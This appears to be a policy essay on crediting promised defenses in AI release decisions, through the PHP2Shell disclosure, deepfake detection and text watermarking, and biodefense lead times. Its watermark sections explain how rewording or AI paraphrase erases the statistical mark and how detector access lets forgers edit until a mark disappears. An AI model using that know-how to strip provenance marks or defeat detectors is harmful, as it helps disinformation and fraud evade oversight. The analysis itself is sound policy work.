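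Landolt and colleagues give three conditions for secrecy to protect users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before someone else finds it, and users must be able to update before attackers can work backward from the patch to an attack. They think AI is undermining all three. Two flaws in PHP, which the press called PHP2Shell, tested each condition in October 2026.

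### PHP2Shell

The PHP flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed a problem while fixing a different issue found by an outside audit. The security team drafted several fixes, but each either broke existing programs, gave attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The work stalled and restarted for months because the team made decisions by consensus, had few people who understood that part of the code, and knew of no working attack. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

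AI-assisted audits ended the stalemate. PHP was scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the Foundation credits later reports with making the danger clear. On July 30 the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program, and on August 11 it reported a working attack that traced back to the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The cloud security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on August 24, and OpenAI reported more on September 18. From August 11 the fix was the Foundation's top security priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock and through weekends.

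The biggest web hosts received the patches before the public release, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. The Foundation seems to have planned that release for October 22. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the identifiers of the two flaws, both rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, began circulating online. The PHP team then announced a release for the next day and reserved the right to release earlier if details came out, according to Redmond (2026) in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*.

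The team released four updated versions of PHP on October 21. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that organizations around the world rushed to respond, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that someone tried to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the release.

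Most of that activity seems to have failed. About five days after the release, Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote that attacks had worked on decoy servers but that he had seen no real breaches, and that none of the public attack programs appeared to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones and kept them private.

By the end of the month, the monitoring firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers started from about 19,000 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network), narrowed these to 240 targets, and broke into 24, mostly on October 23 and 24. To take full control, they had to combine the PHP attack with a separate Linux flaw. On 22 of the firewalls, they only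 installed a way to return later. From the other two, which appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government, they obtained passwords and private keys. This is one company's account, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on it.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had taken over firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks but had not broken into any site running WordPress, the popular publishing software. Palo Alto Networks had early access to a powerful model as a launch partner in Project Glasswing, but attackers still got in through a component that someone else had written. Products that include such components also add a step to disclosure, because their owners generally have to wait for the product's maker to pass on PHP's fix.

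A third flaw became public two days after the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The PHP Foundation thought an attack using it would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). On November 19 the PHP team patched seven more critical problems, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell itself (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Within days another flaw had reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Consistent with Rescorla's argument, a month of intense work on one part of PHP had not obviously exhausted its flaws.

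### How well secrecy held

The first condition narrowly failed, because at least one attacker knew about the flaws by October 17. Whittaker thinks this was someone highly skilled who had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Theft would suggest that too many people knew the details, which is a risk of giving large hosts an early copy. Independent discovery would mean that the PHP team had taken too long.

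Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day, but the patch took another 71 days. Users were safe for most of that time because the people who found the flaw reported it. Calif was working in an OpenAI program and the two may have used similar models, which makes the coincidence less striking. It also makes a wider release more worrying, because attackers with those models could be expected to find the flaw too. GLM-5.3, the open-weight rival to Mythos Preview, became available for download about 54 days before the PHP patch.

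The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Landolt and colleagues say that turning a patch into an attack now takes hours rather than days or weeks, and the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed that an open-weight model can do it cheaply. PHP2Shell was harder to exploit, but the attackers Dream described had a version tailored to one type of firewall two or three days after the release. Dream believes they developed it independently, and they may have started before the patch came out. Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked but that "we got lucky" because the flaws were so difficult to exploit. That seems right, and a developer shouldn't count on the next critical flaw being as difficult.

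### When a reported flaw counts as hardening

A private report of a flaw should earn no credit as an existing defense, because it changes nothing on users' machines and a capable model is known to be able to find the flaw. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public by early September, when PHP was still weeks away from patching a flaw that OpenAI had reported. Until the patch arrived, only the safeguards on such a model could stop attackers from using it against PHP.

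A released patch deserves credit only for the users who have installed it, and it can raise the risk for everyone else by revealing the flaw. Suppose the monthly chance of an attack through the flaw is 1 percent per machine while the flaw is secret, and 5 percent per unpatched machine after the patch is released. If 60 percent of users have installed the patch, the average risk is 0.4 × 5, or 2 percent, double the original risk. The patch lowers the average only once more than 80 percent of users have installed it.

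That comparison changes if attackers can find the flaw without help. If the monthly risk would be 4 percent even with the flaw undisclosed, the patch lowers average risk once more than 20 percent of users have installed it. Landolt and colleagues cite a model by Canann that similarly finds that disclosure helps only if enough users patch and undisclosed flaws are so easy to find that attackers will strike anyway. Capable models therefore strengthen the case for patching and publishing quickly, even though users who don't update remain exposed.

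A fix counts as hardening only once it is installed, and even then the credit should be a little less than the share of machines with the patch, because a patch can be incomplete, as the PHP2Shell fix was. If 70 percent of machines have the patch and there is a 90 percent chance that it fully closes the hole, the expected protection is 63 percent. Patches can also be installed before publication, as they were at the large hosts that got PHP's patches early, and a developer could count those machines right away.

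A private report of a flaw can still support a forecast that the flaw will be fixed, especially when the software's maker has a record of fixing similar flaws on time. Counting on that fix would be giving credit for future hardening, and the AI developer would have to estimate its probability. PHP's record before August 2026 would have justified a low estimate, since the team had known about the underlying problem since 2024 and had not managed to agree on a fix.

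## Promised countermeasures that fell short: deepfake detection and text watermarking

An outsider could have judged the PHP team's next fix by the team's earlier fixes. Most promised defenses have no such history, so a developer has to look at how similar promises turned out. Deepfake detection and text watermarking are two defenses against AI misuse that are old enough for this. Deepfake detection uses software to identify realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people. Text watermarking hides a statistical pattern in AI-written text so that a computer can recognize it later.

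### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar fakes

In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to produce detection tools that anyone could use. More than 2,000 people took part. Facebook published the results in June 2020. The best entry on the public test videos classified about 83 percent of them correctly, but the winner managed only 65 percent on a hidden set.

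The way researchers train detectors helps explain the drop. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a training set of 20,000 real images and 20,000 fakes. The fakes come from just three older generators: one that creates whole images, an early text-to-image model, and one that swaps faces. A detector can learn to separate these fakes from the real images without learning what all fakes have in common. If one generator leaves an odd texture around the hair, a detector can score well by looking for that texture, but it will miss fakes from a generator that doesn't leave it. *VIGIL* tests detectors at five levels of difficulty, ending with compressed and resized images from social media, and existing detectors do worse as the levels get harder.

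Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real item; guessing scores 50 percent. According to the review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), one detector scored around 99 percent on controlled test sets but only 80 to 81 percent on WildDeepfake, a dataset collected from the internet.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people encountered in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector with a nearly perfect AUC that loses half of it is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

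Even a fairly accurate detector may be of little use when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 82 percent of both the fake and the real videos. It catches 82 fakes but also flags 17,982 real videos. At 99 percent accuracy, it would still flag 999 real videos to catch 99 fakes.

### Better detectors in 2025 and 2026

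Some of the gap came from poor tuning. The open-source models that researchers had adapted to Deepfake-Eval-2024 were right 61 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the best commercial detector. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reached 81 percent with one of the simplest open methods by choosing better training settings.

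The generators were improving too. *DF26* (2026) tests detectors on 2,420 fake and 271 real videos of people speaking in public. It notes that modern detectors that score well on older collections, including the one from Facebook's contest, often fail on generators they haven't seen. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

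Two months after *DF26*, *TwinD* (2026) reported a much better result. Its detector averaged 95.6 percent on 17 sets of fakes, all from generators absent from its training, and never fell below 88.8 percent. The best earlier detector averaged 20.8 points less. Another earlier detector, B-Free, nearly matched TwinD on one generator but trailed it by 62.8 points on a second, where it scored at most 37 percent, worse than guessing.

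This is real progress on the problem that defeated the entrants in 2020. But nobody made the benchmark videos specifically to fool TwinD, and a forger who can run a detector can keep altering a fake until it passes. On other test sets, some older detectors still beat TwinD on individual generators. By late 2026, more than seven years after Facebook announced its contest, researchers had delivered a promising detector, but no one had yet shown it protecting people in daily use.

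### Voice Engine and the banks

Some defenses against deepfakes don't require a detector. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes Voice Engine, a model the company developed in late 2022 that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI let a small group of partners use the model, on condition that they got the original speaker's consent, and decided against a wide release for the time being. It also suggested ways for society to prepare. The first was to phase out voice authentication for access to bank accounts and other sensitive information.

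Banks had already had a warning in February 2023, when the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. He made the voice with a tool that ElevenLabs offered to the public, so OpenAI's restraint could do little to keep cloned voices away from fraudsters.

At least some banks didn't follow the advice. In July 2025, almost 16 months after OpenAI gave it, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as enough to move a lot of money. There seems to be no public count of how many have stopped. Companies that sell voice authentication didn't want it abandoned, and ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) rejected the advice within two weeks. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026)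 reports that investors were still putting money into voice biometrics in September 2026. That is only indirect evidence about banks, but the practice doesn't seem to be ending.

OpenAI cautiously held the model back because the defense it had asked for didn't exist yet. A developer that had released such a model in March 2024 on the assumption that banks would drop voice authentication within a year would have been wrong.

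### How a text watermark works

The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among several likely candidates. Before each choice, a program uses the previous token and a secret rule to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the odds of every green token. The lists change at each step, so readers notice nothing. Someone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

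Ordinary text should contain green tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the green list. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose a text has 200 words, each counted as one token, and half the vocabulary is green. Chance alone would give about 100 green words. If the text has 130, the score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. The method reports a watermark when the score is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts.

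If someone rewrites the text so that only 110 green words remain, the score falls to about 1.4. About 8 percent of unmarked texts would reach that score by chance, so the detector can no longer distinguish the text from ordinary writing.

That requires replacing only a third of the words, because each list depends on the previous word, so changing one word also spoils the test for the next. If a student replaces 67 of the 200 words, none of them next to each other, about 134 words now match the green list only half the time. Those words contribute about 67 green words, and the 66 undisturbed words contribute about 43, for a total of about 110.

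The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. A text with 65 percent green words scores 3 at 100 words and 6 at 400. After the rewrite, with 55 percent green words, the text would need 1,600 words to score 4.

The watermarking method also needs sentences that could reasonably continue in more than one way. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica", leaving no choice of word that could carry a watermark. Computer code has the same problem.

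Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google DeepMind. The model generates several candidate tokens, and a secret key and the preceding words determine which one wins a series of knockout rounds. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic reports that Google found no significant difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

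### What editing does to the mark

OpenAI's own figures show the same weakness in textGrain, the text watermark it introduced in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 percent.

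Small edits can badly weaken a watermark, partly because many watermarks check each word together with several words before it. If a watermark uses four preceding words, changing a random quarter of the text leaves all five words intact at only about 24 percent of positions (0.75⁵).

Suppose a school checks 1,000 short passages, 100 of which come from a watermarked model. If those 100 are unedited, the detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 passages that students wrote themselves. If students change a quarter of the words in each watermarked passage, the detector finds only 17, and the 9 false alarms make up about a third of all flags.

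Paraphrasing with another AI model is even more effective. *VOW* (2026) compared several watermarks and found that none stayed reliably detectable after a model paraphrased the text; VOW's own method detected fewer than 10 percent of its marked texts. Replacing words with synonyms reduced detection much less. CREATe, a UK copyright research center, describes a tool whose developer claims it can remove Claude's watermark.

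A watermark can still catch people who copy text without thinking about detection, probably a large group, but it is a weak defense against anyone who does consider it, such as the organizer of a disinformation campaign.

### Four years from prototype to product

OpenAI first tried to detect AI text without a watermark. In January 2023 it released a classifier, a program that judged from a text's style whether AI had written it. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognized only 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

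The next day, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. According to the public summary, users would have ways to know when content was AI-generated, such as watermarks. But the detailed version covered only audio and visual content and set no deadline, so a company could keep the commitment without ever marking text.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a text watermark while working at OpenAI in 2022, and said that November that the company had a working prototype. In August 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9 percent effective when given enough text. OpenAI hadn't released it, partly because nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The company also said that people could defeat the watermark by having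 another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

The EU's AI Act gave AI companies a new incentive to watermark text. Anthropic said it was adding a watermark to comply with the law, and Claude models launched after August 2, 2026, carried one from the start. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed every model from Opus 4.5 onward as marked. OpenAI followed in October but didn't apply its watermark worldwide by default. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that eligible EU users get marked text by default, while businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on.

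OpenAI took nearly four years to go from a prototype to a partial launch. A developer that relied in late 2022 on text watermarks arriving within two years would have been partly right, because Google introduced them in that time, but text from the most popular chatbot would still have had no watermark.

### Who can check for a watermark

Watermarked text protects people only if someone can check it for the mark. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, and to some businesses that need it for compliance. OpenAI accepts applications for access from researchers and expert organizations. Besides false alarms, one reason for caution is that anyone with unlimited use of a detector can edit a text until the mark disappears.

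But secrecy also makes it hard to check that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm Claude's watermark without the key. In the test, the model writes a number and then chooses one of four fruits. With a watermark, the choice should depend on the number in a consistent way. Ten versions of the test showed no effect on Claude Fable 5.1. A redesigned test showed a large shift in Fable's choices and hardly any in those of two Claude models without a watermark. Desyatirikov called the result inconclusive because Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, one of them developed a shift of the same size. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, although an open model without one had shown a shift just as large.

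Each company also has its own key, and Anthropic's detector can't recognize text from other companies' models. A teacher would have to check an essay with each company's detector. Even if none of them found a watermark, the essay could still have come from a model without one.

### What the labeling laws require

Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that computers can detect. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and providers had until December 2 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The European Commission explains that organizations that use AI have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

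In June 2026, the EU published a Code of Practice on how companies can comply. It has about 190 signatories, according to Anthropic. The Commission added guidelines in July, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that they aren't binding and that only the EU's top court can settle what the law means.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty. CREATe calls the two laws very similar, but unlike the EU duty, the California act as passed in 2024 covers images, video and audio but not text. It does more than the EU law to help the public check those media, because it requires large providers to offer a free detection tool.

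Neither law does much about the danger OpenAI raised with Voice Engine, because a fraudster who clones a customer's voice will not label the call. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, criticizes the AI Act for having no rules on identity verification. Labels also do little to help victims of fake sexual images, who can suffer even when every viewer knows the pictures are fake.

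### Why these defenses fell short

| Defense | Announced | Position in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake detectors for general use | 2019 | Strong on new benchmarks, unproven in daily use | Technical limits |
| Detecting AI text by its style | January 2023 | OpenAI withdrew its classifier after six months | Technical limits |
| Text watermarks | 2022 | In use at Google, Anthropic and, mainly in the EU, OpenAI | Weak incentives until 2026; editing since then |
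| Marks on AI images and audio | July 2023 | In use, with public checkers | Coverage |
| An end to voice authentication at banks | March 2024 | Still unfinished in mid-2025 | Weak incentives |

These obstacles call for different responses. More research might give deepfake detectors a lasting advantage, but it would not have made OpenAI release a watermark that already existed. OpenAI would have lost users by releasing it, while most of the benefit would have gone to teachers, publishers and readers. A law that also binds competitors would prevent much of that loss. Banks have a similar problem, since dropping voice authentication inconveniences customers immediately to prevent fraud that may happen later.

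Some AI-generated text can go unmarked even when watermarking works and companies use it. The program that chooses each word adds the watermark, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually leave it out. Anthropic warns that some of its older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings for how the model picks words. Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one capable model that doesn't mark its text, so gaps in coverage matter more than average coverage.

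A developer estimating whether a defense will arrive should therefore consider how soon and how widely it will be used, as well as whether the technology works. In late 2022, a technical expert could reasonably have predicted that text watermarking would very likely work on unedited text, and would have been right. But the same expert could easily have overlooked how long OpenAI would hesitate to use it, or how many models would never have it.

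### What did arrive

Image marking is the best counterexample. OpenAI attaches a signed record of an image's origin and embeds a SynthID watermark in the image itself. The record holds more information, but a screenshot can remove it, while the watermark may survive. OpenAI has a public checker for images and audio, and Anthropic has a free one for the signed records that Claude attaches to files. These measures go well beyond what the companies offer for text, and for OpenAI's images they roughly deliver what the White House commitments promised.

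Even the text watermark is a partial success. Google showed that it could run one at a large scale with no visible loss of quality, and after August 2026 other companies had a legal reason to do the same. Watermarking arrived late, but it works fairly well for identifying unedited text from a few large companies. It did not meet the larger hope that people could tell whether any piece of writing came from AI.

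### Whether two cases justify a general discount

Deepfake detection and text watermarking are well-known disappointments, which makes them a biased sample of promised defenses. Suppose each promised defense has a 62.5 percent chance of arriving on time, the minimum for release in the earlier example. Two chosen at random would both fail about 14 percent of the time, but someone who searched ten promises for failures would find at least two about 94 percent of the time. Two examples chosen because they failed are therefore no reason to lower every estimate.

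The promises are also hard to score. Facebook set a goal for its contest without saying how accurate the detectors should be. OpenAI made a recommendation to banks, which had promised nothing. The White House commitments had no deadline. Nothing here shows that a developer released a model because it expected any of these defenses, so the cases can't be used to test whether giving credit for promised defenses makes them less likely to arrive.

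Deepfake detection and text watermarking support lower estimates of how well some kinds of defense will work. Both have to tell AI content from human content while the people they target can change that content, and improvements in generators can undo earlier progress. A complete software patch, once installed, keeps the same flaw closed however good the attacker's model becomes, so Firefox's next security update warrants less skepticism than a new deepfake detector.

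The voice authentication case is better evidence about defenses that depend on many separate organizations. Banks could stop trusting voices without any scientific advance if they accepted the cost and inconvenience of another method. Hospitals and utilities face the same kind of decision whenever they have to replace an old system. Some banks kept using voice authentication despite a clear public warning, which is another reason to limit credit to work already funded and under way.

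## Defenses against biological misuse that take years to build

Biological defenses usually take years to protect anyone, even once they are funded. A software maker can copy a finished patch to a million machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to pass trials, a factory has to make every dose, and people have to agree to take it. Masks, disease surveillance and cleaner indoor air also need money, equipment and staff. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in software. Nobody can withdraw a vaccine from people who have already had it, so regulators want much more evidence first.

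Early access to a better model speeds up only the part of this work that a model can do. An Ebola outbreak in 2026 gives a rough idea of how large that part is for vaccines.

### A vaccine race in 2026

The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo comes from Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola outbreaks. Scientists identified Bundibugyo in 2007, but no licensed vaccine for it existed when the outbreak began. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, explains in *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* that scientists concentrated on the more common virus because Bundibugyo seemed rare.

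The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds several of the new vaccines. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) takes its September 13 case count from the outbreak's situation report number 122. The reports seem to come out daily, so the first probably appeared around May 15. Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* (2026) covers the next step. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) give the dates of the later steps.

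| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 15 | 0 | Situation reports begin (estimated) |
| July 14 | 60 | Human testing of Oxford University's Bundibugyo vaccine is under way |
| October 26 | 164 | A trial of whether vaccines prevent the disease begins with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the commoner virus |
| November 30 | 199 | Oxford's vaccine enters that trial |

By November 30 the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, even though conditions for a fast vaccine were good. Oxford reused the technology from its Covid-19 vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses before anyone knew whether the new vaccine worked.

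Even if AI had reduced all the work before the first human test to a single day, Oxford's vaccine would still have entered its efficacy trial on about day 140. AI might shorten some later steps, such as planning the trial, but it can't make an immune response develop faster. In the patching game, finding a flaw and writing and testing a fix took about 9 of the 19 weeks. If a model did all of that instantly, every user would have the fix in about 10 weeks, half the time the vaccine would have needed to start its efficacy trial.

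Governments and drug companies have a target for this kind of emergency, the 100 Days Mission. CEPI's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* describes it as a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a declared global health emergency. In this emergency, day 100 fell in late August. About 40 percent of the cases confirmed by November 30 came after September 13, so an effective vaccine delivered on schedule might have prevented many of those later cases. But IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), from the secretariat that tracks the mission, concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas".

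Some of the work can't happen during a head start. The trial in Congo offers vaccines to people who have been in contact with a confirmed case, which is possible only during an outbreak. But researchers can finish the early safety trials and store doses in advance. They had 19 years to do this for Bundibugyo, and other diseases always seemed more urgent. This preparation could easily go undone during a head start too if nobody pays for vaccines against threats that have not yet appeared.

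### Treatments, surveillance, masks and air

A vaccine usually protects against one virus or a few close relatives. Toner, who argues for adaptation in biology as well as software, also suggests broad-spectrum antivirals (drugs that work against many viruses), better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. All the lead times below except the vaccine figure are rough judgments.

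| Defense | What it waits for | Rough lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine for a known virus, using proven technology | Trials and manufacturing | Over 6 months to begin an efficacy trial |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | Trials and steady funding | 5 to 10 years or more |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories, staff and data sharing | 2 to 10 years |
| Stockpiles of respirators (close-fitting protective masks) | Budgets and factory capacity | 1 to 3 years |
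| Cleaner indoor air | Upgrades to one building after another | 5 to 20 years |

Antivirals are in the worst position. IPPS reports that treatments had the steepest cuts in research funding, and its *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* finds most candidate products stuck at phase 1, the first stage of human trials. The US government closed the National Institutes of Health's network of antiviral research centers. An AI developer that had given credit for drugs expected from those centers would have relied on a program that no longer exists. A new international coalition plans to start with projects on two virus families, but it has little money so far, and those projects would only reach early trials.

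Surveillance can be very valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every 10 days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner lets responders act when there are a quarter as many cases. According to IPPS, early detection was again limited in the outbreaks of 2025, and the spread of H5N1 bird flu among US poultry and cattle exposed gaps in the monitoring of animal diseases. Rwanda, for instance, has made some progress by building the 100 Days Mission into its national epidemic plan, but that plan runs until 2040.

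Respirators need no new science, and a good one filters out particles whatever virus they carry, but making enough of them takes time. Suppose a country wants 100 days' supply for a million health workers who each use three a day. That is 300 million respirators, or 30 months of output from a factory that makes 10 million a month. A government could shorten the wait by paying for more factories, though it would have to replace old stock as it expired.

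Better ventilation and filters would also work against unfamiliar germs. If owners upgraded 10 percent of a city's buildings each year, it would take five years to reach half of them. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests AI could speed up the development and deployment of clean-air technology and respiratory protection. AI can probably help with design, but a school still has to buy the equipment and get it installed.

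### Early access for biodefense researchers

OpenAI began treating its models as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that these safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing legitimate work, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research, and limited it to vetted organizations. The next month OpenAI added a program for defenders, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Developers of defensive tools could use the model for free, and selected US government and allied teams could request access. Early participants included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied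 Physics Laboratory, which planned to use the model to screen enzymes. CEPI also got access, partly for the Ebola outbreak.

These were plans, and apparently no public results yet show that GPT-Rosalind has sped up a vaccine or any other defense. When Oxford's vaccine entered the efficacy trial, Teresa Lambe, a vaccine researcher there, credited years of earlier research and longstanding partnerships. In its action plan, OpenAI promises to measure whether its models improve defenses in practice.

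Anthropic has kept tighter limits on its public models. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5 still handed work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, after Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August. Anthropic then worked with the US government to set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. Only US organizations had access when the model launched, so neither Oxford nor the Serum Institute could have used it then for the Ebola vaccine. Anthropic planned to add international partners.

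Anthropic has laboratory results for the first step of drug development, designing a molecule that binds to a chosen target. Across 12 targets, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. On three of the targets, including a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, its best designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier design competitions. The Nipah comparison covers only designs aimed at the same part of the protein. A competition entry aimed at another part did about as well as Anthropic's best.

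This greatly improves design but doesn't remove the later bottlenecks. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted in April that no fully AI-designed drug had yet made it through phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval. If most candidates already stall after phase 1, more designs will mainly add to the backlog, as AI-generated bug reports have for volunteer maintainers. Biodefense programs would therefore help more if they also paid for trials and manufacturing.

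The access programs also need a fair way to decide who is a defender. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes matching access to a tool's risk and using clear, consistent criteria to verify that users are legitimate. These decisions may matter for longer in biology than in software, because defenders will need access through these programs for years.

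### Whether biology favors the attacker

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because a pathogen keeps spreading while researchers work. The outbreak in Congo fits this argument, but it was natural, so it isn't evidence of how easy an attack would be.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. OpenAI's action plan stresses that "biology is physical" and that useful progress depends on laboratories, materials and skilled institutions. A model supplies none of these, so its release may add less danger than its test scores suggest. These obstacles are a good reason to lower the estimate of harm, but they already exist, so a developer can count them without giving any credit for future hardening.

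Another reply is that defenders can stay ahead by using better models. In Toner's version, scientists use the newest model to develop vaccines against viruses designed with an older one. She thinks this could work to some extent in some cases. The difficulty is again time, since a better vaccine design still needs trials and a factory. The argument works better for a treatment already in storage when the threat appears.

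Some biological defenses can be updated quickly, much like software. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, describes a new screening method meant to guard against misuse of AI design tools. A company could adopt such an update much faster than a government could build a vaccine plant. If most suppliers have agreed to install an update by a certain date, a developer might reasonably give some credit for it, reduced to account for attackers who would get around it.

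Defenders' best long-term hope is probably protection that doesn't depend on identifying the pathogen. If most public buildings had clean air and every health worker had a good respirator, there would be no obvious way to design a virus that evades these protections. Defenders might then have the advantage in biology, but anyone making a release decision in 2026 has to account for the years before then.

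### How long a head start would have to be

A head start of three or four months, which is realistic in cybersecurity, would be enough to design a vaccine and perhaps begin testing it in people. Filling a respirator stockpile or noticeably improving surveillance would take about two or three years, and new antivirals or cleaner buildings could take a decade. Rivals have been catching up in months, at least in hacking and general ability, so a temporary head start is unlikely to last long enough. A developer should instead plan to restrict the most dangerous biology capabilities indefinitely, while giving vetted researchers continuous access.

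Credit for a future defense is also worth less the longer the defense takes to arrive. In the earlier example, a defense promised for month 6 cut harm over 24 months from 24 units to 9.6. A defense promised for month 30 would not reduce harm in that period, even if it were certain to arrive. Over 60 months it would cut harm from 60 units to 36, but the developer would be relying on governments continuing to fund the work for 30 months. Averages are also a poor guide, because most of the harm could come from a single epidemic that starts in month 3.

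Credit for future hardening is easier to justify when the defender is a large software firm. Such a firm has a record of fixing flaws and can ship a patch within months. If it misses a deadline, that soon becomes visible, so the AI developer can tighten access again before most of the harm occurs. In biology, the developer might not discover its mistake until an epidemic was under way, when withdrawing the model would do little good. The developer also can't cite a good recent record, since funding for many of the promised defenses has been falling.

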